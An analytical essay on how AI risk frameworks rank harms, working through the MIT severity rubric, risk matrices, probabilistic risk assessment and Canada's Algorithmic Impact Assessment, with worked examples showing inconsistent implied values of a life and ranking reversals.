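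So the rubric ranks the first three risks C, B, A. When the company measured them in money, A ranked well above B. The rubric reverses them because a breach's rating rises from 3 to 4 once it affects more than a million people, whether the thief gets their email addresses or their psychiatric records.

Some harms have no column on the severity scale. Saeri and colleagues told experts to rate a risk to the welfare of AI systems using the column for human and civil rights, adjusting it where appropriate, but experts found this difficult. They left the results out of their main figures and warned readers not to treat the low ratings as a judgment that the risk is unimportant. They add that the study probably undercounts harm to animals for the same reason.

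### The implied price of a life

The rubric has numbers for both deaths and dollars, so readers can calculate the exchange rate between them. Doing so means interpreting "casualties" at level 3 as deaths, which seems right because level 2 already covers severe injuries.

| Point on the scale | Deaths | Financial loss | Dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of level 3 | 99 | $100 million | about $1 million |
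| Top of level 4 | 1 million | $10 billion | $10,000 |
| Floor of level 5 | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The regulatory figure of $14.2 million is about 14 times the first of these prices, 1,420 times the second and 142 times the third. At that figure, 99 deaths would equal a loss of $1.4 billion, well inside level 4, and a million deaths would equal $14.2 trillion. A loss of $100 billion would equal about 7,000 deaths rather than a million.

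It is fair to object that each level covers a range, so two harms at level 4 don't have to be equally bad. But the boundaries between levels do commit the rubric to a ranking, and they give nearly the same prices:

- A loss of $101 million is a 4 and 99 deaths are a 3, so the loss ranks higher. A loss of $99 million is a 3 and 100 deaths are a 4, so the deaths rank higher. Both can be right only if a life is worth about $1 million.
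- A loss of $100 billion is a 5 and exactly a million deaths are a 4, so the loss ranks higher. A loss of $10 billion is a 4 and slightly more than a million deaths are a 5, so the deaths rank higher. Both can be right only if a life is worth between $10,000 and $100,000.

No single dollar value per death fits both the bottom and the top of level 4. The top of the level is 100 times the bottom in the financial column, but 10,000 times the bottom in the physical column, which runs from 100 deaths to a million. The implied dollar value of a death is therefore 100 times lower at the top of the level than at the bottom.

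One could try to defend both boundaries by arguing that a dollar matters more in a very large loss, because such losses bring down banks and put whole regions out of work. The rubric's description of level 5 financial harm as economic collapse is consistent with this argument, but $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output. An assessor who follows the description will therefore reserve level 5 for much larger losses than one who follows the dollar figure.

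Saeri and colleagues first set the floor of level 5 at $10 billion. They then tested the scale on six experts, who thought aloud as they used it, and found that this floor was too low. Some AI risks already cause more damage than that every year, and work on global catastrophes usually uses a threshold of $100 billion or more. They raised the floor to $100 billion but left the top of level 4 where it was, so a loss of $50 billion now has no level. They acknowledge the gap and explain that a sixth level would have made the scale harder to use without making it much more precise. The change also brought the implied price of a life at that boundary closer to the regulatory one, though that was probably not the reason for it.

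The same arithmetic works for privacy. The top of level 2 places a breach that exposes 1,000 people alongside a loss of $1 million, or $1,000 per person. The top of level 3 places a breach that exposes a million people alongside a loss of $100 million, or $100 per person, and alongside 99 deaths, which makes one death equivalent to about 10,000 exposed people. Columns without numbers can't be compared this way. Saeri and colleagues ask how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression, but they don't answer. They think making the anchors equivalent across columns would take a separate expert study devoted to the scale.

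### Thresholds joined by "or"

Laws and company policies also set thresholds in both deaths and dollars. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most advanced AI models, defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Dividing $1 billion by 50 gives $20 million per person, which is reasonably close to the regulatory figure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company complies with such laws, uses nearly the same thresholds but counts only deaths, not injuries.

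OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own policy, sets the bar for severe harm much higher, at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If this means 2,000 people and $200 billion, the price is $100 million per person. Other readings give anything from about $20 million to more than $400 million. (The definition may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was on the way, though the company was still applying the existing framework in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which it published on 1 September.)

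The implied dollar value of a life is about 10,000 times higher in the Preparedness Framework than at its lowest in the MIT rubric. A good objection to this comparison is that an "or" in a threshold only means that either condition is enough to trigger a duty. Similarly, a building's alarm may go off at a certain temperature or a certain density of smoke, but that doesn't mean the two are equally bad.

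The history of SB 53 supports the reply. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly describes an earlier draft with limits of 100 people and $1 billion. A later Assembly analysis describes a version that lowered the first limit to 50 people and left the dollar figure unchanged. The implied price per person had doubled from $10 million to $20 million, but it is hard to believe that legislators had changed their minds about what a life is worth. The law also counts a death and a serious injury alike. Presumably no legislator thinks they are equally bad, but both are bad enough to bring the duty into force.

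This reply works as long as there is one threshold and everything above it gets the same treatment, but not once somebody uses the levels to decide which harm to address first. If a company sends its one spare engineer to the level 4 risk before the level 3 risk, it has acted on the judgment that losing $101 million is worse than 99 deaths. The reply also fails when analysts average the levels, as Saeri and colleagues did to rank their 24 risks, because every rating then affects the order, whichever column it came from. The reply would have worked for Mylius's original scale, which compared harms only within a column, but it doesn't work for the survey's version.

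Even a simple trigger can miss a serious incident that falls just short of both its conditions. An incident that killed 45 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither condition in SB 53, though most people would think it worse than one that killed 51 people and damaged no property, which would meet one.

### When only the highest level counts

The MIT rubric has the same blind spot at every level. Under its rule, the severity of a risk is the largest of its ten column ratings:

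severity = max(physical, infrastructure, property, financial, …, privacy)

Suppose one system kills 90 people, costs its users $90 million and exposes the records of 900,000 people. Each harm is rated 3, so the system is rated 3. Another system that exposes the records of 1.1 million people and does no other damage is rated 4, so it ranks higher. If the first system's developer prevented all the deaths and financial losses, the system's rating would still be 3 because of the leak, and would not reflect the improvement.

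Adding the ten ratings would be worse than using the highest one. A risk with a 2 in every column would total 20, while a risk that killed two million people and was negligible in the other nine columns would total 14. Adding also counts some damage several times, since a single blackout could appear under infrastructure, property and financial loss. The highest-level rule avoids both problems and is easy to apply.

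Assessors could partly fix this problem with a small change: compare the highest levels first and, where these tie, count how many columns reach that level. A risk with five 3s would then rank above a risk with one. This method doesn't require adding unlike harms together, but it still assumes that a given level is equally severe in every column, and it would still rank the leak of 1.1 million records above the system that killed 90 people.

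Severity ratings also depend on whether harms are rated one incident at a time or together. The current version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* has 13 categories, including new ones for psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. It reports that its language model's ratings now match expert consensus about as closely as two human experts' ratings match each other. But it rates each incident separately, so it misses harms that build up across many events, such as the loss of jobs to automation. If the invented company's hiring tool were reported one applicant at a time, each refusal might be rated 1, for noticeable bias, although the 20,000 refusals together are a 3.

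Environmental harm looks much less severe in incident records than in expert forecasts. On an earlier page of the MIT AI Risk Repository, only one incident had scored above negligible for direct environmental damage. The experts in the survey, who rated the whole risk over five years, gave environmental harm a 12% chance of reaching the catastrophic level even with practical efforts to reduce it. They may be too pessimistic, but an incident database would seldom include a data centre's electricity use, however much damage it did.

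### Ranking from order alone

*AI Harmonics* ranks without numerical severities, but in its main experiment the things it puts in order are groups of people and not harms. The data are 816 expert annotations of AI incidents, each recording a type of harm and who suffered it. The method has three steps:

1. Put nine groups in order of severity. The example order runs from artists and content creators in first place to the general public in ninth, with vulnerable groups seventh and government eighth.
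2. For each type of harm, find the share of annotations that falls on each group.
3. Plot the cumulative share against the group's rank divided by nine, and measure the area under the curve.

The area is the score, and a higher score means a higher priority. Political and economic harm ranks first at 0.85, followed by physical harm and psychological harm at 0.73 each. Financial and business harm ranks last at 0.51.

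The curve makes the method look more complicated than it is. Each group adds its share multiplied by the average height of the curve over that stretch, so with nine groups the area simplifies to:

score = (average rank of the groups harmed − 0.5) ÷ 9

A score of 0.85 means that the average rank was about 8.15. Averaging ranks brings back the problem that Stevens identified with averaging ordinal data. *AI Harmonics* points out that giving the general public a severity of 10 instead of 9 would not change any result, but this is only because the formula replaces the severity numbers with evenly spaced ranks. If one harm falls entirely on the fifth group, and another falls half on the first group and half on the eighth, the formula ranks the first harm as more severe because its average is 5 rather than 4.5. Whether that ranking is right depends on how much worse the eighth group's harm is than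 the fifth's, which a rank order doesn't show.

The order of the severity levels is sometimes enough to compare two types of harm. Suppose that, at every level, the share of cases at that level or above is at least as large for one type as for the other. That type's average score will then be at least as high under any numbering that gives more severe levels higher numbers. If neither type meets this condition, which one scores higher depends on the spacing between the numbers.

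A second problem is that the example order ranks harms by who was harmed, not how badly, so a minor nuisance to the general public scores 9 while the death of an artist scores 1. *AI Harmonics* describes the order as illustrative and invites users to supply their own, so the ranking of political harm above physical harm shouldn't be taken as a finding about which is worse.

The paper tests how stable its results are. The researchers swapped randomly chosen neighbours in the order once, twice or five times, with 20 trials of the single swap. The rankings of harm types hardly changed, with correlations between them of 0.97 or higher, where 1 means an identical ranking. They also deleted up to 80% of the annotations at random, and the types at the top and bottom mostly kept their places. These tests suggest that small disagreements and missing data have little effect on the rankings.

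Larger disagreements about the order can change the scores much more. Reversing an order of nine takes 36 swaps of neighbours, so five swaps leave most of it intact. When the researchers allowed any order, the scores for political and economic harm and for physical harm each ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. The example order gives political and economic harm a score of 0.85, almost the highest possible. Somebody who thought that harm to vulnerable groups or workers was the most serious would start from a different order and might well end with a different ranking.

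*AI Harmonics* also proposes applying its formula to MIT's incident ratings, using the five severity levels in place of the nine groups. This would at least measure how bad the harms were. But ranking privacy harms against physical injuries by their average levels would require a 3 for one to be as bad as a 3 for the other, and Mylius declined to claim that it is.

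## Combining severity and likelihood in a risk matrix

A severity level leaves out likelihood. On the MIT scale, two million deaths are a 5 whether they are almost certain or barely possible. Many organisations add likelihood by using a risk matrix, a grid of severity against likelihood. The tool is common outside AI. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, mention its use in highway construction, counterterrorism and drinking water safety.

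A typical five-by-five matrix works like this:

1. Give the harm a severity level from 1 to 5.
2. Give it a likelihood level from 1 to 5, for a stated period.
3. Multiply the two levels to get a score from 1 to 25.
4. Colour the score green (acceptable), yellow (watch, and reduce if possible) or red (act).
5. Work down the list from the highest score.

Suppose the invented company's team uses the severity levels it found on the MIT scale. It sets its likelihood levels at under 1%, 1 to 10%, 10 to 50%, 50 to 90%, and 90% or more. Scores up to 5 are green, 6 to 12 are yellow, and anything higher is red.

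| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Score | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: biased screening | 3 | 5 (90%) | 15 | red |
| B: leak of records | 4 | 3 (20%) | 12 | yellow |
| C: help with a biological attack | 5 | 1 (0.01%) | 5 | green |
| D: loss of trust in election information | 2 to 5 | unknown | 2 to 25 | any |

The team would start with A and might never get to C. If it ranked by severity first and used likelihood only to break ties, the same estimates would reverse the order to C, B, A.

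A score of 5 is very low for a risk with 200 expected deaths a year. A near-certain loss of $5,000 also scores 5, with severity 1 and likelihood 5. A 20% chance of losing $20,000 scores 6, so by these scores the company should deal with it before the risk with 200 expected deaths a year.

The matrix multiplies the numbers that label its severity and likelihood levels, not the quantities behind them, so its score only resembles expected harm. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that nobody would try to multiply the words "high" and "moderate", but that multiplying them seems plausible once numbers replace the words. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), at least one AI developer's framework similarly multiplies ratings for likelihood, severity and "observability" to get a score between 1 and 64, without making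 clear where the ratings come from.

### Scores that depend on the numbering

If the numbers are only labels, an organisation can number the levels in either direction. Some companies give the worst level the highest number, and others give it a 1. In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (2014), Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel tried both systems on an oil-industry example in which a drilling crew faced three possible outcomes.

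| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $1–5 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (first) | 2 × 3 = 6 (second) |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $5–20 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (second) | 4 × 2 = 8 (third) |
| Blowout | 5% | over $20 million | 2 × 6 = 12 (third) | 5 × 1 = 5 (first) |

In the last column, the lowest score is the most urgent, so the blowout moves from last place to first although no estimate has changed. With a loss of $50 million for the blowout and the midpoints of the ranges for the other two, the expected losses are $2.5 million for the blowout, $1.25 million for the well-control problem and $1.2 million for the lost fluid. The more common system, in which 6 is worst, therefore ranks the three in the reverse order of their expected losses.

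The invented company has the same problem. If it renumbered its levels so that 1 was worst, A would score 3, C would score 5 and B would score 6. A would still rank first, but C would rank above B.

Thomas and colleagues also moved the boundaries between probability levels. With 6 as the worst level, they set each level's upper limit at a fixed multiple of the limit below it, then varied the multiple. At a multiple of 2.15, the well-control problem ranks first. At 2.2, it ranks last and the blowout ties for first. At 2.25, the blowout ranks last. It is hard to see why a drilling company should prefer one of these multiples to another.

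### Rare catastrophes at the edges of the grid

The top severity level usually has no upper limit. In the drilling example, it covers every loss above $20 million. Thomas and colleagues note that a $20 million loss would therefore fall in the same level as one of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost after the Macondo blowout.

The invented company's top level does the same with deaths. Human extinction would kill about eight billion people, 4,000 times as many as C, but both are a 5. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening this year, extinction would mean 800,000 expected deaths, against 200 for C, and both would score 5. A 2% chance of two million deaths would score 10 and rank above extinction, although it means only 40,000 expected deaths. (These figures count only people alive now. Counting future generations would widen the gap.)

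The bottom likelihood level can cause the opposite mistake because it covers every probability under 1%. C would still score 5 if its probability were 1 in 100 million, even though its expected deaths would fall from 200 to 0.02. A 0.5% chance of killing 50 people would score 3 and rank below it, despite having 0.25 expected deaths, more than ten times as many.

A longer assessment period wouldn't help much. At a constant 1 in 10,000 per year, C's probability over a century is slightly under 1%, so C would stay at the bottom likelihood level.

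A likelihood scale can also fail to separate very frequent events, because they all get the top rating. Krisper repeats an example that risk analyst Tony Cox and colleagues applied to a US military standard. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both probably get the highest frequency rating, so the second leak ranks higher because each spill is more severe, even though the first leaks more fuel in total, at 52.5 pounds a week.

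In its guidance on *Safety Risk Matrices*, the UK Ministry of Defence requires each axis to span the full range of outcomes considered possible. For general-purpose AI, that could mean a severity scale from one injury to extinction and a likelihood scale from near certainty to one in many millions. A five-level scale can cover either range only if each level is very wide.

### Adding levels instead of multiplying them

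On a scale with evenly spaced logarithmic levels, each level is a fixed multiple of the one below it. The correct way to combine two such scales follows from the definition of expected harm. Let L be the likelihood level and S the severity level, and suppose that each step up multiplies the quantity by ten:

probability = p₀ × 10^L

size of harm = h₀ × 10^S

expected harm = p₀ × h₀ × 10^(L + S)

Here p₀ and h₀ are constants that fix where the scales start. They are the same for every risk, so ranking by expected harm means ranking by L + S. If likelihood rises by a factor of a per level and severity by a factor of b, the rule becomes a weighted sum:

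log(expected harm) = constant + L × log a + S × log b

For example, if severity rises a hundredfold per level and likelihood only tenfold, each severity level should count twice as much.

Multiplying the severity and likelihood levels gives a different order from adding them. Suppose each level on both scales represents a tenfold increase over the one below. A risk with severity 5 and likelihood 1 then has ten times the expected harm of one with severity 3 and likelihood 2. Their sums, 6 and 5, rank the first risk higher, but their products, 5 and 6, rank the second higher. Among risks with the same sum, and therefore the same expected harm, the product is largest when the two levels are equal and smallest when they are furthest apart. Multiplication therefore ranks rare catastrophes and frequent minor harms too low relative to risks whose two levels are closer together.

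Adding also solves the numbering problem, because reversing both scales reverses the order of the sums. ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, already uses addition. As Krisper describes it, engineers rate a hazard's severity, how often drivers are exposed to it and how well they can control it on roughly logarithmic scales, then add the three ranks. A total of 7 triggers the lowest of four sets of safety requirements, and a total of 10 triggers the strictest.

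However, adding the scores instead of multiplying them would not change the invented company's ranking, since the sums are 8 for A, 7 for B and 6 for C. The problem is the levels, because one likelihood level runs from 50% to 90% while another runs from 1% down to zero. Even if each level on both axes spanned a factor of ten, expected harms within one cell could differ by a factor of almost 100, so only a gap of two or more between sums would guarantee that the risk with the higher sum has the greater expected harm.

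All this assumes that every harm comes in the same unit. For different kinds of harm, the formula needs a weight for how bad one unit of each kind is:

log(expected harm) = log(probability) + log(number of units) + log(weight of one unit)

The company could use prices as weights. The table below uses the company's own prices for a wrongful refusal and an exposed record, and the US Department of Transportation's value for a death. Logarithms are to base 10.

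| Risk | Expected number a year | Log | Price per unit | Log | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18,000 refusals | 4.3 | $10,000 | 4.0 | 8.3 |
| B | 400,000 people exposed | 5.6 | $100 | 2.0 | 7.6 |
| C | 200 deaths | 2.3 | $14.2 million | 7.2 | 9.5 |

The order is now C, A, B. But if a wrongful refusal should be valued at $1 million, A's total rises to 10.3 and A comes first. If exposing one person's records should be valued at $10,000, B's total rises to 9.6, narrowly above C's. In either case, the original price was too low by a factor of 100. An error of that size always shifts the total by 2, or two full levels on a tenfold scale, just as mistaking a probability of 1 in 10,000 for 1 in 100 would.

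A matrix that doesn't price harms has the same weakness, but it is harder to see. The anchors of its severity scale, wherever they come from, set how much each kind of harm counts against the others. In the MIT rubric, the implied price of a life falls a hundredfold between the bottom and the top of level 4, enough to move a risk two levels on a scale where each level is ten times the one below. Saeri and colleagues accept that some imprecision in comparing kinds of harm is unavoidable when one scale covers 24 risks. They may well be right, but an error of two levels would decide most comparisons in a five-level matrix.

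Published advice conflicts on whether one matrix should cover different kinds of harm. In guidance quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, England's National Health Service wants one matrix to handle clinical, financial and reputational risks. They also quote an ISO standard that lists the difficulty of comparing risk levels across categories of consequence as a limitation of risk matrices. The Ministry of Defence allows a single matrix for diverse losses if they can be expressed in common terms, such as money. An organisation that can do that already has a common unit and could calculate expected harm directly.

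### Worse than chance

Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) is the best-known critique of these grids. Its most surprising result is that a matrix can rank risks less accurately than a coin toss. The blog Eight to Late (2009) works through the argument and calls the possibility of ranking errors "seriously counter-intuitive".

The result depends on how severity and frequency are related. Vatanpour and colleagues explain Cox's example, a two-by-two matrix for risks whose frequency falls as their severity rises:

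frequency = z − severity

Let both quantities run from 0 to 1, divide each axis at 0.5, and set z at 0.75. A risk that is low on both axes gets a low rating, and a risk that is high on one axis gets a medium rating. Now take two risks:

- Severity 0.3 and frequency 0.45 are both low, so the rating is low. The product is 0.135.
- Severity 0.1 is low but frequency 0.65 is high, so the rating is medium. The product is 0.065.

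The matrix rates the smaller risk higher, and it does the same for any two risks on this line that get different ratings. Every risk rated low has a product of at least 0.125, and every risk rated medium has a smaller one. The matrix therefore ranks these pairs less accurately than random guessing, which would be right about half the time.

The invented company's risks follow the same pattern, with severity levels of 3, 4 and 5 and likelihood levels of 5, 3 and 1. Vatanpour and colleagues expect this negative correlation to be common, because people work hardest to prevent the worst events, which makes them rarer.

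A five-by-five matrix has 300 pairs of different cells. In 100 of them, one risk is higher on both axes, so its expected harm must be greater if the levels mean the same thing for every kind of harm. The matrix is most reliable for these pairs, but an organisation hardly needs it to rank them. In another 100, the two risks share a level on one axis, and the one that is higher on the other axis probably has the greater expected harm. In the last 100, one risk is more severe and the other more likely, and the order of the levels doesn't settle which is worse. All three pairs formed from A, B and C are of this last type.

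Cox's line is an invented case, so Vatanpour and colleagues tested the problem on real figures for twelve infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, but the matrix still put the observed infections in the right order by risk level. Its main fault was coarseness, since the largest risk it rated low was 1,000 times the smallest risk with that rating. The researchers produced a clear reversal in the ranking only by adding data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that Cox was right in principle, but that the problem had limited practical scope in their data.

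The test has a weakness that matters for unlike harms. The frequencies came from health records, but the researchers assigned the severities by judgment, in powers of ten. They gave HIV a severity of 100,000 and TT virus a very low 10. TT virus was vastly more common, so its calculated risk was 3, against 0.1 for HIV. The "correct" order in the test therefore depends on the judgment that HIV is 10,000 times as bad as TT virus. If HIV were judged a million times as bad, it would rank above TT virus.

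### What matrices do well

Defenders of the matrix mostly recommend it for limited uses. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, finds it effective for getting timely results in a workshop and for presenting data, though he admits that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. The Ministry of Defence describes it as a screening tool for deciding which risks to treat first and which to leave for now. Vatanpour and colleagues think that building a matrix can start a useful discussion among staff about what might go wrong. They oppose abandoning it, provided that people use its output to inform a decision rather than to replace one.

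Prompting discussion is the most convincing of these uses. If the company's engineer rates C's likelihood a 1 and its biologist rates it a 3, they will have to explain why, and that conversation is useful whatever the final score. Even Thomas and colleagues, who compare matrices to bloodletting, concede that an approach that gets people talking about risks may be better than doing nothing. But they found no published scientific study showing that matrices improve decisions.

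Using a matrix for screening is harder to defend. In a passage that Wolters Kluwer reproduces, Cox writes that a matrix can be very useful for screening if severity and likelihood rise together, but that it can be "worse than useless" if one falls as the other rises. A green score would take C off the company's list before anyone had looked at it closely, which is the kind of oversight screening is meant to prevent.

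Matrices also appeal to organisations with little data. Nobody has a record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to calculate a frequency, and *AI Harmonics* favours ordered levels where nobody can measure the distances between harms. This is a good reason to rate harms in order, but not to multiply the ratings, because multiplication relies on those missing distances. An organisation that knows only the order of its levels should report that A, B and C are unranked, or choose between them on grounds it can state.

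### Escalation rules and numerical ranges

The simplest repair is to send every risk at the top severity level, 5, to senior managers, whatever its likelihood, and use the score to rank only the rest. This would take C out of the green zone. But the rule needs a minimum probability, or the 1 in 100 million version of C would reach senior managers too, so the company would still have to estimate very small probabilities.

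Another repair is to define the levels with numbers and space them evenly on a logarithmic scale. Levine (2012) argues in *Improving risk matrices* that logarithmic axes distinguish better between hazards that vary widely in size. If each level is ten times the one below it, a probability of 1 in 10,000 is four steps below certainty and 1 in 100 million is eight, so the two versions of C would no longer get the same score. Alberta's method for drinking water safety plans assigns a number to each frequency and consequence level, calculates the risk from those numbers, and uses the matrix only to display the result.

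Numerical levels also make errors easier to find. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, propose a framework for public warnings that includes a consistent way to evaluate them. A weather service can compare hundreds of warnings with what happened. An AI company can check its risk estimates the same way for biased screening and perhaps for leaks, but hardly for a biological attack that it expects once in 10,000 years.

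Scores also depend on how the team divides up its risks. B's 20% chance of a leak scores 12. If the team listed four routes to the same leak, each with a 5% chance, each route would score 8, and B might rank lower. The ISO standard warns that a matrix can't add risks together, so low risks can't be combined into a medium one, however many there are. The team can avoid this problem by calculating the combined probability before assigning a level.

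Even a correct ranking of risks would not be enough to decide which safeguards to buy. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) shows that when the benefits of safeguards are uncertain and correlated, buying them in order of priority can reduce risk less than choosing the best set. Suppose the invented company could buy two filters against biological misuse that fail on the same disguised questions. Each looks excellent on its own, but once the company has one, the other adds almost nothing, and the money would be better spent on the hiring tool.

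### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a more thorough alternative. Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment in aerospace and nuclear power to estimate accidents that have rarely or never happened. They break an accident into a chain of steps, estimate the probability of each, and combine them. In the AI version, assessors go through a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to the outside world, and the areas of life it could affect. For each, they write scenarios that lead from the system to a harm. A simplified calculation for misuse has three steps:

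P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

For risk C, the invented company might put these at 0.5, 0.002 and 0.1, which multiply to give 1 in 10,000. If the last two figures were each ten times too low, the correct result would be 1 in 100. Splitting up the estimate helps the team see which figures to investigate, though it doesn't make the estimate accurate.

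Assessors then assign each scenario one of six severity levels, which start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. Most of the likelihood levels span a factor of ten, and they run down to 1 in 100 million. This makes a much wider risk matrix, which gives each pair of levels a risk level from 0 to 9 without multiplying them.

Wisakanto and colleagues set the death thresholds first and translated them into other harms, so the exchange rates are fairly consistent. At four of the six levels, the dollar threshold works out at $10 million per death, not far from the US regulatory figure. On most levels, about 300 people out of work for a year or more count the same as one death. (Two entries look like misprints. The dollar threshold for the fourth level is a tenth of what the pattern predicts, and the fifth level starts at 15,000 people out of work, after 12 million for the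 fourth.)

Discrimination and privacy have no separate rows, so the hypothetical company would have to enter A and B in dollars. Each comes to $200 million if it happens, based on the company's own prices.

| Risk | Severity level | Likelihood level | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| C, at 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| C, at 1 in 100 million | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Extinction, at 1 in 10,000 | 6 | 5 | 8 |

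Unlike the company's own matrix, the wider scales separate extinction from C, and C from its remote version. But A, B and C now tie, even though C's expected cost is about 16 times A's and 71 times B's at these prices and the regulatory value of a life. The levels are still too broad to show the difference, since one severity level runs from 40,000 to 3.5 million deaths and one likelihood level includes both a 20% and a 90% chance.

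The table also escalates nearly every risk in its top column. A risk of 500 million deaths or more falls below risk level 6 only at the lowest likelihood level, which is for odds beyond 1 in a trillion. A 1 in 100 million chance of 500 million deaths therefore gets a 6 and outranks C, even though it has 5 expected deaths and C has 200. Wisakanto and colleagues defend giving such risks attention by arguing that the size of a global catastrophe and its "reasoned non-trivial plausibility" matter more than a precise probability. But a probability of 1 in 100 million is hard to call non-trivial, and the ranking of such remote risks depends almost entirely on judging the loss of 500 million people to be more than 250 times as bad as the loss of two million. One could argue that it is, because societies might not recover.

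When several scenarios arise from the same aspect of a system, the report card shows the highest risk level among them. Averaging could hide a serious risk, but with this method one scenario at level 7 looks the same as ten scenarios at that level. A separate grid shows the difference by counting the scenarios in each cell. If assessors disagree widely, they compare their reasoning, revise their estimates, and use the highest revised estimate. This guards against underestimation but gives the most pessimistic assessor a lot of influence over the result.

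The method takes a lot of work, and its output is less certain than a table of numbers makes it look. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that people struggle to tell one very low probability from another, that estimates for unprecedented events are hard to validate, and that two teams may not get the same results. Their tool was a spreadsheet in early user testing when they described it. But they require assessors to record the assumptions and evidence behind each estimate, which may be more useful than the final number. A critic who doubts C's rating can ask why the team put the chance of misuse at 0.002, whereas the company's original matrix gave critics only a score of 1 to question.

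## Impact assessments that add up points

The Canadian government ranks its own AI systems with a questionnaire, which is much quicker than probabilistic risk assessment. Federal departments must complete this questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before using an automated system to make or support decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit. The total score puts the system in one of four levels. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) compares the questionnaire with one for US federal agencies and one from Microsoft. Only the Canadian one calculates a score while people fill it in.

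### From answers to duties

The version in force has 65 questions on risk, covering six areas, and 41 on mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a page dated May 2026. The Secretariat sets management rules for federal departments.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of all points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
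| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |
| Total | 65 | 169 | |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Add the points from the risk questions to get the raw impact score.
2. Add the points from the mitigation questions. Consultation can earn 10, while data quality, procedural fairness and privacy can earn 67 between them.
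3. If the mitigation points reach 80% of their maximum of 77, which takes 62 points, deduct 15% from the raw score.
4. Divide the result by 169. A score of up to 25% is Level I, 26 to 50% is Level II, 51 to 75% is Level III, and 76% or more is Level IV.

The main duties at each level, in the 2023 text of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, are these:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
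|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | none | at least one expert | at least one expert | at least two experts |
| Public notice | none | plain-language notice | notice and published documentation | notice and published documentation |
| Human role | system may decide alone | system may decide alone | human makes the final decision | human makes the final decision |
| Approval | none | none | head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

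The Secretariat has since revised the directive. Its draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), added a public notice and a senior official's approval at Level I, but left the human role and the approvals at Levels III and IV largely unchanged. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the top two levels still require a human to make the final decision.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning model used in employment insurance show 30 risk points, 29 mitigation points and Level I. The department probably used an earlier version of the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which allowed at most 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points. With those maximums, mitigation was 63%, too low for the deduction, so the score stayed at 30 out of 126, or 24%. Three more risk points would have raised it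 to 26% and put the model in Level II, which would have required a review by an outside expert.

Near a boundary, the deduction can matter more than any single risk. Under the current version, a system with 99 risk points scores 59%, so a human must make each final decision. If its mitigation score rises from 61 to 62, its total falls to about 84 points, just under 50%, and the system may make final decisions without a human. The extra mitigation doesn't have to address the risks that earned the points, so good privacy safeguards can help offset points for a danger to health. A department could also consult nobody and still qualify for the deduction, because it needs 62 mitigation points and the other questions are worth 67.

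### One grave harm against several mild ones

Suppose a department has two tools. One sorts applications for small business grants, and its mistakes cause delays and some unfair refusals. The other decides which reports of drug side effects need a closer look, and if it misses a serious one, patients could die.

The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) sets out the questions. Eight of those in the impact area have four possible answers, mostly ranging from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". In this example, the four answers are assumed to earn 1, 2, 3 and 4 points.

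| Question | Grants tool | Drug-safety tool |
|---|---|---|
| Rights and freedoms | 2 | 1 |
| Equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy | 2 | 1 |
| Health and well-being | 2 | 4 |
| Economic interests | 2 | 1 |
| Environment | 1 | 1 |
| Reversibility | 2 | 4 |
| Duration | 2 | 4 |
| Being wrongly included or overlooked | 2 | 4 |
| All other risk questions | 45 | 40 |
| Raw impact score | 60 | 60 |

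Both tools score 36%, which is Level II. On the five questions about kinds of harm, the grants tool scores 9 and the drug-safety tool scores 8. The drug-safety tool rightly scores higher on the questions about reversibility, duration and mistakes, but the grants tool makes up the difference because it uses more personal data and shares it more widely.

This happens because a sum is compensatory, meaning that a point counts the same wherever it comes from. Raising three answers from "little" to "moderate" therefore adds as much as raising health from "little" to "very high". The drug-safety tool also cannot score higher for its gravest harm, because it already has the highest answer on health, which applies whether one person dies or a thousand do.

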